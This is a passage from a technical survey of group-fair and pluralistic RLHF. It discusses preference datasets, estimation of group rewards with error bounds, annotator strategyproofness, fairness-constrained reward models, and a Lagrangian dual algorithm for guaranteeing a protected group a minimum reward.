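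Which group agreed most depended on how the researchers measured agreement. Latino raters agreed with each other most by a standard measure of inter-rater reliability, but White raters agreed most, and multiracial raters least, by the share who gave the most popular answer. So knowing a rater's ethnicity isn't enough to tell what that rater will consider unsafe.

DICES contains safety ratings of single responses, with no preferences between pairs. It could help define a safety cost for each group, but it has no helpfulness labels for learning the target population's reward. Its two sets contain only 350 and 990 conversations, all of them attempts to provoke a chatbot, so it is probably more useful for checking a trained model than for training one.

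Meta's Community Alignment dataset comes closest to providing the data required for the two-oracle problem. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli et al., 2025) describes its 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 annotators in the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India. For 2,582 prompts, at least ten people judged the same set of responses. A trainer could use these prompts to compare groups directly and the rest of the data to estimate each group's reward. However, a set of ten annotators may include only one or two members of a small group.

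The researchers also surveyed 15,000 people in the same countries. Within every country, preferences varied widely between secular and traditional values, and between self-expression and security. A protected group defined by nationality would therefore contain people who want quite different answers.

| Dataset | Who gave the labels | What they labelled | Could it supply r₁ and r₂ for two groups? |
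|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 28 annotators, with GPT-4 | Helpfulness and harmlessness of the same pairs | No, only for two criteria |
| PRISM | 1,500 people with detailed profiles | Responses to their own prompts | Yes, but with little data for small groups |
| DICES | 104 US raters for one set; US and Indian raters for the other | Safety of single responses | Only a safety cost for each group |
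| Community Alignment | 3,603 people in five countries | Sets of four responses, some shared | Yes, and it allows some direct comparison |

If the responses are too similar, comparisons will not show how groups' preferences differ, even when we know who the annotators are. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a user who writes, "I'm struggling with a loss." Some people would want a reply that draws on their faith, and others would want a secular one. If the model almost never writes the religious reply, collecting more labels will not show who prefers it.

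This happens often. When the researchers drew four responses from a model in the usual way, at least one expressed traditional values only 15% of the time, on average across 21 models. Asking for four responses at once that "represent diverse values" raised this to 60%. They then trained models towards particular values on both kinds of data. Models fine-tuned on the usual responses beat the original about half the time, while those fine-tuned on the more varied responses won about 70% to 90% of the time. GPT-4o both chose the preferred responses and judged the results, so the experiment shows what a method can learn from varied data but doesn't measure how satisfied people would be.

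In Latham and Moharrami's basic set-up, both responses come from the reference policy, so this problem can arise. But their analysis also covers any fixed way of choosing pairs, as long as the pairs differ in enough respects to estimate both rewards. A trainer can therefore choose varied responses before labelling starts.

### When nobody recorded the group

Many datasets leave out who gave each label. According to Zhang and colleagues, Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data contain 169,352 comparisons from 115 annotators but do not show which annotator made each one. *compar:IA* (2026) describes the French government's site for comparing chatbots and mentions optional questions about which broad categories users belong to only as a possible future addition.

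Without that information, very different populations can produce the same data, so the trainer can't tell a small protected group with mild preferences from a larger one with strong preferences. In the two-response example, the target population supplied 90% of the pooled labels and the protected group 10%, and A won about 68% of the comparisons. A would still win about 68% if the protected group made up 26% and both groups had a reward gap of 2 rather than 1.

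*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) shows that even the average reward across the population cannot be learned from anonymous comparisons. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) adds that a forced choice can hide that some people would rather have answered "neither".

Richer labels help the trainer learn how each person's preferences go together. If each annotator ranks three responses, for example, the trainer can learn whether people who prefer A to B also tend to prefer B to C. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) reports that such rankings are necessary to identify hidden types of annotator, and that pairwise preferences are not enough. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) qualifies this by saying that binary labels fail when the trainer has no additional structure to rely on.

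Clustering supplies that structure by assuming people belong to a small number of types. It works best when the trainer knows which comparisons came from the same person, even if that person is anonymous. *Clustering and Inference From Pairwise Comparisons* (2015) treats each user's choices as a list of numbers, projects these lists into fewer dimensions and groups users who are close together. It can then fit a separate Bradley–Terry model to each cluster. With r types and m items, this takes on the order of r · m comparisons per type, ignoring logarithmic factors. An earlier method needed about r^1.5 · m³.

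These figures assume that users compare items from one common list. PRISM's participants wrote their own prompts, so a trainer would first need features that relate a response about abortion to one about cooking. Other methods alternate between guessing each annotator's type and fitting a policy for each type, but they also need the right model of how people choose. In a toy experiment, *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences* (2023) recovered two annotators' preferences from data that didn't show who gave which label, but its model already specified the correct number of annotators and how they behaved.

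*On the identifiability of mixtures of ranking models* (2022) observed that researchers did not fully understand when data determine a mixture of Bradley–Terry models. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026) explains that even when the data do determine the mixture, they don't determine which type is which, because swapping the labels "type 1" and "type 2" leaves the mixture unchanged.

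The most serious problem for a welfare guarantee is that clusters may not correspond to the protected group. A cluster might consist of people who like short answers, drawn equally from the target population and the protected group. A floor for that cluster would protect people with that preference, but the protected group could still fall below its minimum. To connect clusters with a real group, the trainer needs outside information about membership, such as a survey of a sample of annotators.

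### Annotators who misreport

Annotators who know how a trainer will use their labels may try to influence the result. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) studies k annotators who each compare n pairs and may answer as if they had preferences other than their own. A method is strategyproof if no annotator can expect to gain by misreporting their preferences, whatever the others do.

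Suppose responses have two features, detail and caution. Response A scores 0.5 on each, while B scores 0.75 on detail and 0 on caution. One labeller cares only about detail and the other only about caution. If both are honest, A has a total reward of 1 and B has 0.75, so a trainer who maximises the total chooses A, and the first labeller gets 0.5. But if the first labeller pretends to dislike caution as much as they like detail, A's apparent total falls to 0.5, so the trainer chooses B and the first labeller gets 0.75.

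Kleine Buening and colleagues use this example against the method of Zhong and colleagues, and a similar one against MaxMin-RLHF. They also prove that, in the worst case, a single dishonest labeller can reduce the average reward from near its maximum to almost nothing.

Making a method fully strategyproof also reduces the average reward it can guarantee. With k labellers, such a method achieves at most 1/k of the best possible average reward in the worst case, or a tenth with ten labellers. The proof relies on the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem about voting. By this theorem, when there are three or more options, a voting rule that nobody can manipulate must either follow one voter or ignore all but two of the options.

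Their alternative accepts a small incentive to lie. It estimates each labeller's reward weights, with a margin of error, and takes the median weight for each feature. It then chooses the policy with the best result under the least favourable medians that the margins allow. Medians resist exaggeration: if three labellers give a feature weights of 1, 2 and 3, and the third claims 30, the mean rises from 2 to 11 but the median stays at 2. With probability at least 1 − δ, a labeller gains no more from lying than a constant times

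κ · √( (d + log(k/δ)) / n ),

where d is the number of features and κ is large when that labeller's pairs provide little information about some policy the trainer might choose. Lying therefore becomes less worthwhile as each person labels more pairs.

The guarantee assumes that a policy can change the average of each feature without affecting the others. This is rarely possible in language. For example, adding warnings also makes an answer longer. A median over all labellers also protects a minority poorly, because if 90% want A and 10% want B, the median is A. To protect a group, a trainer would have to take medians within each group, and would still depend on people reporting their group honestly.

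Kleine Buening and colleagues do not analyse a floor, and adding one changes the incentives. In the two-response example, suppose the trainer fixes the protected group's reward for A at 0 and sets a floor of 0.4. With honest labels, the estimated reward for B is 1, so the policy must give B 40% of the time. If the group's members chose B in only 62% of comparisons instead of 73%, its estimated reward would fall to 0.5, and the policy would have to give B 80% of the time. Members would therefore get B more often by understating their preference for it. If the trainer instead fixed the reward for B at 1 and estimated the reward for A, they would get B more often by exaggerating that preference.

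## Estimating each group's reward and its error

After the labels are collected, the trainer has to fit a reward function to each group's choices and estimate how wrong that function might be.

Even in the two-response example, sampling error can leave the protected group below its floor. The protected group's reward for A is fixed at 0, so the trainer only has to estimate its reward for B, whose true value is 1. Members should choose B about 73 times in 100 comparisons, which gives an estimate of log(73/27), or 0.99. But roughly one such sample in twenty will contain 81 or more choices of B. With 81, the estimate rises to 1.45, and a policy that chooses B only 28% of the time appears to meet a floor of 0.4. The group's true average reward is then 0.28, which is 0.12 below the floor.

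### Fitting one reward per group

A trainer can't estimate a separate number for every possible response, so theorists usually describe responses by features. A feature map φ(x, a) turns a prompt x and a response a into a list of d numbers. Latham and Moharrami assume each oracle's reward is a weighted sum of these features, r_k(x, a) = ⟨θ_k, φ(x, a)⟩, where the weights θ_k are unknown. They scale the features so that φ(x, a) has length at most 1 and assume θ_k has length at most B, so all rewards lie between −B and B.

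For record i, let Δ_i be the features of the first response minus those of the second, and let y_i be 1 if group k chose the first response and 0 otherwise. Maximum-likelihood estimation picks the weights that make the group's labels most probable:

θ̂_k = the θ with ‖θ‖ ≤ B that maximises Σ_i [ y_i log σ(⟨θ, Δ_i⟩) + (1 − y_i) log σ(−⟨θ, Δ_i⟩) ].

This is logistic regression on feature differences, run once for each oracle. The sum is concave in θ, so standard software can find the maximum. The limit B keeps the estimate finite. Without it, a group that chose the same response in all ten comparisons would appear to have an infinitely strong preference.

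### Coverage and identifiability

How well the labels determine θ_k depends on how the paired responses differ. The feature-difference covariance summarises this:

Σ_∞ = E[Δ Δᵀ], with Σ_N = (1/N) Σ_i Δ_i Δ_iᵀ as its sample version.

Its smallest eigenvalue, s, measures how much the pairs vary in the direction where they vary least. If s is zero, some combination of features never differs within a pair, so the labels carry no information about its weight. Identifiability is the assumption that s is above zero.

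The assumption rules out both the prompt-only shifts described earlier and features that always change together. If every response with a warning is exactly 50 words longer than its rival, nobody can tell from the labels whether a group values warnings or length.

Even when s is positive, it may be small. With a single feature that is 0 for response A and 1 for response B, s is 0.5 if the reference policy gives each response half the time, because half the pairs then contain both responses. If the policy gives B only 5% of the time, about 95 pairs in 1,000 contain both, and s falls to 0.095. Latham and Moharrami assume that the reference policy gives every response a nonzero probability, which excludes a model that never produces B. They add that this assumption alone doesn't ensure good coverage.

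Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, show the harm of thin coverage with an example of three responses whose true rewards are −1, 0.1 and 0.9. Annotators compare the first two many times but the second and third only once. If that single label favors the second response, a trainer who relies on the maximum-likelihood estimate fails to choose the third, which is the best. This trainer's expected loss stays above 0.1 however many times annotators compare the first pair. A pessimistic trainer ranks responses by the lowest reward consistent with the data, and their error shrinks to zero as those comparisons increase.

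### The size of the error

Latham and Moharrami take their error bound from the same work by Zhu and colleagues. With probability at least 1 − 2δ/3, both oracles' estimates satisfy

‖θ̂_k − θ_k‖_V ≤ β_N, where β_N = C · √( (d + log(3/δ)) / (γ_B² N) + νB² ).

Here V = Σ_N + νI, and ‖v‖_V means √(vᵀVv). This norm weights errors more heavily in directions where the pairs varied more. The small number ν makes V invertible, and it can be zero if the sample varies in every direction. C is a universal constant whose value the bound does not specify, and β_N is the confidence radius.

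The curvature constant is

γ_B = 1 / (2 + e^(2B) + e^(−2B)).

This is the slope of the logistic function at the largest reward gap the model allows, 2B. Raising a gap from 0 to 1 moves the probability of choosing the better response from 0.50 to 0.73, which is easy to detect in data. Raising it from 5 to 6 moves the probability only from 0.993 to 0.998, so distinguishing the two gaps takes a very large sample.

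The confidence radius limits the error in the weights. For the reward itself, the corresponding limit is

ε_k = min{ 2B, β_N · max over (x, a) of ‖φ(x, a)‖_(V⁻¹) }.

Each estimated reward is then within ε_k of the true one, for every prompt and response. Because this bound covers all responses at once, it still holds for a policy the trainer chose after looking at the data. With at least (32/s) · log(3d/δ) comparisons, we can replace the maximum with 1/√(s/2 + ν), and the whole statement holds with probability at least 1 − δ.

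For example, suppose C = 1, ν = 0, B = 1, d = 10 and δ = 0.05. Since the features have length at most 1, the eigenvalues of Σ_∞ sum to at most 2 when the pairs come from the reference policy, so s is at most 2/d = 0.2. If s = 0.2, the best case, then 10,000 comparisons give an ε_k of about 1.13. This is useless for rewards between −1 and 1, because a response with an estimated reward of 0 could have any true reward in that range. With 1,000,000 comparisons, ε_k is about 0.11. A floor of 0.4 is then useful, although the true reward could still fall short of it by more than a quarter.

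Ten features is far fewer than the 768, the size of a standard sentence embedding, that Latham and Moharrami use in their experiment. More features mean more weights to estimate and a lower best possible s, so going from 10 to 768 multiplies the data needed for the same error by about 4,200.

Assuming B = 1 is also restrictive, because no pair of responses can then split a group more unevenly than 88 to 12. Raising B to 3 allows splits of up to 99.8 to 0.2, but it multiplies the data needed for the same error by about 1,800. Even if we accept an error three times as large, in line with the wider reward scale, the factor is about 200. *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (2025) points out that one response often beats another almost every time in real applications, so bounds that grow exponentially with the reward scale quickly become vacuous. Its algorithm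 avoids this exponential growth but relies on exploring and collecting new comparisons, which an offline trainer cannot do.

In an appendix, Latham and Moharrami give a second version of the confidence radius that replaces the unknown C with numbers a trainer can compute. This radius is the smaller of two bounds. The first has the same form as before, and in the example it gives an error of 1.98 at 10,000 comparisons and 0.20 at 1,000,000. The illustrative choice of C = 1 was therefore somewhat generous.

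The second bound uses the actual spread of the labels, measured by the Fisher information, and its leading term grows with 1/√γ_B instead of 1/γ_B. But it has larger constants and is worse than the first bound at B = 1 and B = 3. It starts to help only when B is above about 3.3 and the sample is very large. At B = 4, it cuts the number of comparisons needed for an error of 1 from about 3.8 billion to about 1.35 billion, which is still far more than any preference dataset contains.

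In the experiment on PKU-SafeRLHF, the longer of the two fitted weight vectors had a length of about 116. If B were 116, γ_B would be about 10⁻¹⁰¹, and ε_k would equal its cap of 232. The average learned scores lay between about −1.9 and −0.6, so this limit on the error is too loose to be useful. Latham and Moharrami also say that the learned scores do not measure true welfare. The bound is a worst case over every weight vector of the permitted length, so the actual error may be far smaller, but a trainer cannot verify that from the formula.

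### Rewards that the linear model cannot represent

All these bounds assume that the true reward is a weighted sum of the chosen features. Suppose the protected group likes warnings in answers about medicine and dislikes them in jokes. If the only relevant feature records whether a response contains a warning, no single weight on that feature is right for both. With more labels, the estimate settles on a compromise and ε_k shrinks towards zero, so the trainer becomes more confident in an estimate that is still wrong.

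A richer feature map makes this less likely. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) describes the common practice of replacing a pretrained language model's final layer with a linear layer that outputs a score, and training only that layer. The score is then linear in fixed features, as the bounds require. But a group's true reward may not be linear in those features, as Latham and Moharrami acknowledge.

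Many reward models fall outside the theory altogether, because developers train the whole network on the comparisons. The features then change along with the weights, so there is no fixed φ and no fixed Σ_N. Latham and Moharrami allow the trainer to substitute any other limit on the error that holds for every response, and their later results still go through. Such a limit is hard to find. The existing theory for more flexible models mostly bounds something else:

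- *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) covers general parametric reward models. It bounds the average prediction loss on new comparisons, using Rademacher complexity, a measure of how well a class of models can fit random labels. A low average loss is compatible with a large error on responses that rarely appear in the data, and a trained policy may favour exactly those.
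- *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks* (2025) bounds regret, the reward lost by following the estimated reward instead of the true one. It assumes that people's preferences are mostly clear, with few near-ties. An inaccurate reward can still put the best response first, which keeps regret low. A floor needs more than this, because it depends on how much reward the group gets as well as on which response comes first.
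- *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) comes closest to what a floor requires. Its bound adds an approximation error, which shrinks as the model gets larger, to a sampling error, which shrinks with more data and grows with the size of the model. The method also uses labels tied to two fixed reward thresholds, and the smaller of the two datasets controls the sampling error.

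Under the third bound, a trainer with a misspecified model would have to add the approximation error to ε_k. That error depends on how smooth the true reward is, which the trainer cannot observe directly from preference labels.

### Why small groups suffer most

If every group labels every pair, each oracle has the same N. Usually, though, people label different pairs, and a small group supplies few labels. Each group's error scales as one over the square root of the number of comparisons it supplies. In the earlier example with 1,000,000 comparisons in total, a group that supplies 10% of them has an error of about 0.36, and a group that supplies 1% has an error of 1.13. The majority's error is still about 0.11. A protected group is often a minority, so the guarantee tends to depend on the least reliable estimate.

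MaxMin-RLHF, the method by Chakraborty and colleagues that favours the worse-off group, fits a separate reward for each group and inherits this problem. In SharedRep-RLHF, Mukherjee and colleagues try to reduce it by assuming that all groups care about the same few traits in different proportions. They write each group's weights as

θ_u = B w_u.

The matrix B (unrelated to the limit B above) has d rows and K columns, with K much smaller than d. Each column is a trait, such as conciseness, estimated from every group's labels. The vector w_u contains group u's weights on the K traits. These weights are non-negative and sum to 1. In a neural reward model, this means adding one shared linear layer and a small output for each group. With 768 features and two traits, a minority group's labels are needed to estimate only one number, the share of its weight on the first trait, instead of 768.

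The idea is sound, but the stated guarantee is too strong. Mukherjee and colleagues claim that every group's error shrinks as the total number of comparisons, N, grows, however few of them the group supplied. But if a group supplied none, its weights w_u don't appear in the likelihood, so every choice of them fits the data equally well, no matter how much data other people supply. The proof mistakenly treats the groups' separate errors as a single vector measured on all N records.

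A correct bound would need one term for the error in the shared traits, which shrinks as any group adds data, and another for the error in the group's own weights, which shrinks only as that group adds data. The bound by Zhong and colleagues for multi-party training has both terms. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) describes a similar method, low-rank reward modelling, in which a new annotator must still provide some comparisons to fit the K weights, though very few may be enough.

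To keep its estimates conservative, SharedRep-RLHF subtracts an uncertainty term from each group's estimated average reward before identifying the worse-off group. This term comes from the flawed bound, so it is the same for every group, whether a minority with 50 labels or a majority with 5,000.

The theorem that the shared estimator outperforms separate ones assumes that, for at least one prompt, every permitted reward model gives each response a different score. This assumption fails as written because the permitted models include one that scores everything zero. According to another result, the worst-off group is the one whose reward produces the policy with the highest entropy. This cannot hold in general, because adding a constant to one group's reward can change which group is worst off without changing the policy that reward produces.

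The experiments are more encouraging. Mukherjee and colleagues invented two groups for each task and scored responses by formula. For film reviews, the majority wanted short text, while the minority gave positivity a weight of 70% and brevity 30%. For school mathematics problems, both groups gave correctness a weight of 20%, with the rest going to brevity for the majority and to step-by-step, Socratic explanations for the minority. The table compares the minority's average scores under a reward model with separate outputs, as in MaxMin-RLHF, and one with shared traits.

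| Minority share of data | Reviews, separate | Reviews, shared | Maths, separate | Maths, shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.590 | 0.687 | 0.239 | 0.310 |
| 5% | 0.628 | 0.690 | 0.137 | 0.288 |
| 10% | 0.647 | 0.706 | 0.194 | 0.293 |
| 15% | not tested | not tested | 0.317 | 0.277 |
| 20% | 0.673 | 0.725 | 0.296 | 0.270 |

A policy trained on the true formulas scored 0.808 on reviews and 0.415 on mathematics. Sharing helped most when the minority was small. On mathematics, separate models did better once the minority reached 15%, perhaps because the group then had enough data of its own and the shared traits only restricted the model. The separate models' score also fell from 0.239 to 0.137 when the minority grew from 1% to 5%. More data should not lower the score, so training runs probably vary by more than the reported margins of 0.002 to 0.004.

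In a third test, on dialogue, the majority was the worse-off group. With a 1% minority, sharing raised the minority's score from −0.038 to 0.017 but lowered the majority's from −0.119 to −0.329. The shared version therefore did worse by the max-min rule that both methods are meant to follow.

### Constraining the reward model instead of the policy

Choi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Aware Reward Optimization*, deal with unequal errors more directly. Their method, FARO, leaves the policy's objective alone and requires the reward model to predict different groups' choices about equally well. Each comparison carries a sensitive attribute, such as gender, that should not affect the result. It may also carry an unrestricted attribute, such as age, that may. For each pair, the reward model assigns a probability to the response that the person actually chose. FARO offers three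 ways to compare these probabilities:

- **Demographic parity** requires the average probability to be nearly the same for every group.
- **Equalised odds** requires this separately for pairs that the model ranks correctly and pairs that it ranks wrongly.
- **Counterfactual fairness** requires it among people with the same unrestricted attribute. Despite the name, the definition involves no counterfactual.

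Training alternates between two steps. The first fits the reward model to the preference data, with a penalty for each violated constraint. The second raises the penalty weights on constraints that are still violated and lowers the others, keeping each weight between 0 and a limit R. After T rounds, the algorithm returns the average of the fitted parameters. To save computation, FARO compares every group with one reference group instead of with every other group. Nine groups then need 8 comparisons instead of 36, but two groups that are each within 0.05 of the reference may be as much as 0.10 apart.

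Choi and colleagues state that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the remaining unfairness is at most

ρ + Õ(R/√T) + O(√(log(1/δ) / n_min)),

where ρ measures how imperfectly the first step fits the model and n_min is the size of the smallest group. More computing reduces the first two terms. Only more data from the smallest group reduces the third, so constraining the reward model does not remove the need for minority labels.

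The proof does not fully establish the stated result. It assumes convexity, but the constraints are not convex even for a linear reward, and neural networks are generally not convex either. The algorithm also restarts from random parameters in every round, and the average of several separately trained networks may not behave like any of them. The third term is also incomplete because it applies to a reward model fixed in advance, whereas a model fitted to the same data needs an extra allowance for its flexibility.

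Even a perfectly fair reward model does not guarantee any group a minimum reward. In the two-response example, suppose the reward model does not take the group as an input. Trained on pooled labels, 90% of them from the target population, it assigns the chosen response an average probability of 0.59 for that population and 0.41 for the protected group. Exact parity is possible only if A and B receive the same score. Training a policy on equal scores leaves it the same as the reference policy, so if the reference policy gave B 5% of the time, the protected group still gets B 5% of the time.

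Choi and colleagues give two results about the final policy. The first shows that its unfairness is at most that of the reference policy plus √(2 · KL), where KL is the divergence between the two policies. A policy that stays close to the reference policy therefore can't become much less fair, but the result doesn't show that fairness improves. The bound is uninformative once the divergence reaches 0.5, because the added term is then at least 1 and unfairness, as a difference between two probabilities, can't exceed 1.

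The second result, the important one, is that a fair reward model produces a policy at least as fair, up to a small slack, as the policy an unconstrained reward model would produce. The proof relies on the claim that less unfairness in the reward always means less in the policy, which Choi and colleagues assert without proving. A small example shows that this claim can fail. Suppose each group labels its own prompt, with equal and unlimited numbers of labels. The target population's reward gap is 1 and the protected group's is 3. The reference policy gives the target population its preferred response 50% of the time and the protected group its preferred response only 5% of the time.

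An unconstrained reward model recovers both gaps. Training on its rewards at η = 0.5 gives the target population its preferred response 88% of the time and the protected group 96%. This reward model violates demographic parity because the protected group's clearer preferences make its choices easier to predict. The best model that satisfies parity raises the target population's gap to 1.56 and lowers the protected group's to 0.69. After training on these rewards, the target population gets its preferred response 96% of the time and the protected group 17%.

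The experiments don't settle what happens to a trained policy either. Choi and colleagues trained reward models on PRISM for three small language models and tested them on BBQ, a set of multiple-choice questions about social stereotypes. On questions too ambiguous to answer, demographic parity cut Gemma-2-2B's bias score from 14.7 to 6.8, with accuracy almost unchanged at about 63%. The other two models had smaller reductions. In a second test, the reward model picked one of ten generated responses. With equalised odds, those it picked were 19% as toxic as ordinary ones for Gemma, but 91% to 93% as toxic for the other models.

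In both tests, the reward model chose among existing answers, so neither involved fine-tuning a policy. The BBQ test compared FARO with the original language models but not with a reward model trained on PRISM without constraints, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from the fairness constraint and how much from training on preferences. A test on US census data did include an unconstrained model, and a demographic parity constraint reduced the gap between groups from 0.037 to 0.007 without lowering accuracy. However, that task was to predict whether someone has a job, which is very different from choosing what a language model should write.

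## Finding the trade-off that meets the constraint

After estimating each group's reward, the trainer must find the best policy for the target population among those that meet the floor. There are too many policies to compare one by one, so Latham and Moharrami reduce the problem to a search over a single number, the multiplier λ. Their method is easiest to follow with the true rewards r₁ and r₂, which the trainer later replaces with estimates.

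### The Lagrangian and the dual problem

Write J(π) for the target population's average reward minus the KL penalty. The Lagrangian adds the protected group's surplus over the floor, multiplied by λ:

ℒ(π, λ) = J(π) + λ · (E_π[r₂] − J_min), with λ ≥ 0.

A policy below the floor loses value in proportion to its shortfall, and a policy above it gains. For a fixed λ the constraint is gone, and the trainer can maximise ℒ over all policies. The dual function is the value of that maximum:

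g(λ) = max over π of ℒ(π, λ).

If a policy meets the floor, the added term is zero or positive, so ℒ is at least J. For every λ, g(λ) is therefore an upper bound on the best value of J among policies that meet the floor. The dual problem is to find the λ that gives the lowest bound. In the two-response example with η = 1 and a floor of 0.4, multipliers of 0, 1 and 2 give bounds of 0.620, 0.600 and 0.820. The lowest possible bound is 0.580, at λ ≈ 0.595.

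The best policy that meets the floor also has a value of exactly 0.580. This equality between the lowest bound and the best achievable value is called strong duality. It holds because J is concave in the policy's probabilities, the protected group's average reward is linear in them, and some policy strictly exceeds the floor (Slater's condition). Here, always giving B exceeds the floor by 0.6.

The condition matters when the floor is close to the highest reward the group could get. With a floor of 1, only the policy that always gives B qualifies, and it has no slack. The bound then keeps falling as λ grows, so no finite λ gives the answer. With an impossible floor of 1.1, the bound falls without limit.

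A trainer can check Slater's condition from the estimates. The policy that always picks the response with the highest estimated r₂ gives the group the highest estimated reward. If that reward exceeds the floor by more than the possible estimation error, the policy's true reward also exceeds the floor, so the condition holds.

### The best policy for a given multiplier

For a fixed λ, each response has a combined reward r_λ = r₁ + λr₂. The policy that maximises ℒ is the Gibbs policy, which reweights the reference policy just as ordinary KL-penalised training does for a single reward:

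π_λ(a | x) = π₀(a | x) · exp(r_λ(x, a)/η) / Z_λ(x), where Z_λ(x) = Σ_a π₀(a | x) · exp(r_λ(x, a)/η).

The reason takes one line of algebra. For any policy π and any prompt x,

E_π[r_λ] − η · KL(π ‖ π₀) = η log Z_λ(x) − η · KL(π ‖ π_λ).

On the right-hand side, π appears only in the last term. That term is zero when π equals π_λ and negative otherwise, so π_λ is the only maximiser.

In the two-response example, A's combined reward is 1 and B's is λ, so the Gibbs policy outputs B with probability σ((λ − 1)/η).

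At the right multiplier λ, the floor leads to the same policy as a weighted sum with weights of 1 and λ, but the trainer chooses the floor and then solves for λ, which is 0.595 at η = 1 and 0.959 at η = 0.1. If the trainer lowered η from 1 to 0.1 but kept λ at 0.595, the policy would give B 1.7% of the time instead of 40%.

### Slope and curvature

Putting the Gibbs policy back into the Lagrangian leaves a function of one variable:

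g(λ) = η · E_x[log Z_λ(x)] − λ · J_min.

Huang and colleagues derived the same closed form in 2024 for floors relative to the reference policy. Differentiating it once and then again gives

g′(λ) = E_{π_λ}[r₂] − J_min,

g″(λ) = (1/η) · E_x[Var_{π_λ}(r₂)].

The slope of g with respect to λ is the protected group's expected reward minus the floor. Its curvature is the variance of that group's reward across responses to the same prompt, averaged over prompts and divided by η. A variance can't be negative, so g is convex, and raising λ never lowers the group's expected reward.

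If the slope is zero or positive at λ = 0, the unconstrained policy already meets the floor and the trainer can keep it. Otherwise, the right λ is the one where the slope reaches zero, because the group's reward there exactly equals the floor. The curvature is zero only if the group is indifferent among all the responses to each prompt, in which case no value of λ could change its reward.

The multiplier λ also gives the rate at which J falls as the floor rises. In the example, raising the floor from 0.40 to 0.41 lowers J by about 0.006, or roughly λ times the increase. The multiplier is thus the rate at which the floor trades one group's reward for the other's.

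### How far to search

Slater's condition also limits how large the multiplier can be. Let λ* be the multiplier that minimises g, and suppose a policy π̃ exceeds the floor by ρ. Then ℒ(π̃, λ*) = J(π̃) + λ*ρ. This can't exceed g(λ*), which is a maximum over all policies, and g(λ*) can't exceed g(0), because λ* minimises g. Rearranging gives

λ* ≤ (g(0) − J(π̃)) / ρ.

In the example, g(0) is 0.620. The policy that always gives B has J = −0.693 and ρ = 0.6, so λ* is at most 2.19. The reference policy has J = 0.5 and ρ = 0.1, which tightens the limit to 1.20. Any policy with slack gives an upper limit on λ*, so it can be worth trying several.

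In practice the trainer minimises an estimated dual, ĝ, built from the estimated rewards r̂₁ and r̂₂. The search interval [0, R] must contain the minimiser of ĝ, and an interval that contains the true multiplier may be too narrow. Suppose the trainer estimates the target population's reward gap as 2 when it is really 1, but estimates the protected group's reward correctly. Then ĝ has its minimum at λ = 1.595. A search over [0, 1.20], which is valid for the true rewards, would stop at 1.20 and return a policy that gives B only 31% of the time.

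Computing the limit from the estimated rewards as well fixes this. With the reference policy as π̃, the formula then gives R = 4.34, which is large enough.

### Algorithm 1

Latham and Moharrami's Algorithm 1 is projected gradient descent on the estimated dual:

1. Start at λ₀ = 0. If the Gibbs policy there already meets the estimated floor, return it.
2. Otherwise, form the Gibbs policy at the current λ_t and compute the slope h_t, which is the group's estimated reward under that policy minus J_min.
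3. Set λ_{t+1} = Proj_[0, R](λ_t − h_t / L). The projection replaces a value below 0 with 0 and a value above R with R.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for a chosen number of rounds and return the last policy.

While the group is below its floor, the slope is negative, so subtracting it raises the multiplier. The number L is an upper limit on the curvature. A quantity confined to an interval of width w has a variance of at most w²/4, so the trainer can use

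L = (1/(4η)) · E_x[(max_a r̂₂(x, a) − min_a r̂₂(x, a))²].

In the example, the protected group's rewards range from 0 to 1 and η = 1, so L = 0.25. If the estimates equal the true rewards, the algorithm proceeds as follows.

| Round | λ | Probability of B | Slope | Objective J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.269 | −0.131 | 0.620 |
| 1 | 0.524 | 0.383 | −0.017 | 0.589 |
| 2 | 0.591 | 0.399 | −0.001 | 0.580 |
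| 3 | 0.594 | 0.400 | −0.00003 | 0.580 |
| Limit | 0.595 | 0.400 | 0 | 0.580 |

The first update is 0.131/0.25 = 0.524, and two updates bring the probability of B within 0.001 of the floor. Imposing the floor lowers the objective by 0.040, from 0.620 to 0.580.

The speed depends on L being close to the real curvature, which is between 0.20 and 0.24 along this path. Latham and Moharrami also give a cruder limit of B²/η, where B bounds the length of the reward weights. With B = 1, this limit is 1 instead of 0.25, and reaching the same accuracy takes 19 updates.

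Because L is never smaller than the curvature, the multiplier rises toward its target without overshooting, so every policy along the way leaves the group slightly below its floor. After T updates, the estimated shortfall is at most L times the final multiplier divided by T + 1. A conservative variant of the algorithm ends above the floor.

### Finite lists of candidates

Every step of Algorithm 1 needs exact averages over prompts and responses. These averages are computable when each prompt has few candidate responses, because Z_λ(x) is then a short sum. For example, a service that chooses among ten prepared answers could use the algorithm without changes.

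Latham and Moharrami's experiment on PKU-SafeRLHF is of this kind, and its only candidates are the two recorded responses to each prompt. They maximized safety subject to a floor on average helpfulness, set 70% of the way from the reference policy's average score to the highest average possible with these responses. On the training prompts, the estimated shortfall fell from 0.239 under the reference policy to 0.0006 under the trained policy, while the average safety score rose from −1.90 to −1.60. On the test prompts, the trained policy's estimated shortfall was zero.

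Fitted reward models, not people, produced these scores. The run also departed from the theory by using an adaptive step size of up to 1 and taking the policy at the average multiplier rather than the last one. With η = 0.3 and fitted weights of length 116, the cruder limit implies a step size of about 0.00002, so a shortfall of 0.24 would raise λ by only five millionths. The range-based L would probably have allowed much larger steps that the theory still covers.

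### Sampling from a language model

A language model can produce too many different responses for anyone to compute the sum Z_λ(x) over all of them. Latham and Moharrami assume that the trainer can compute the Gibbs policy anyway, and call this a substantial assumption for unrestricted text.

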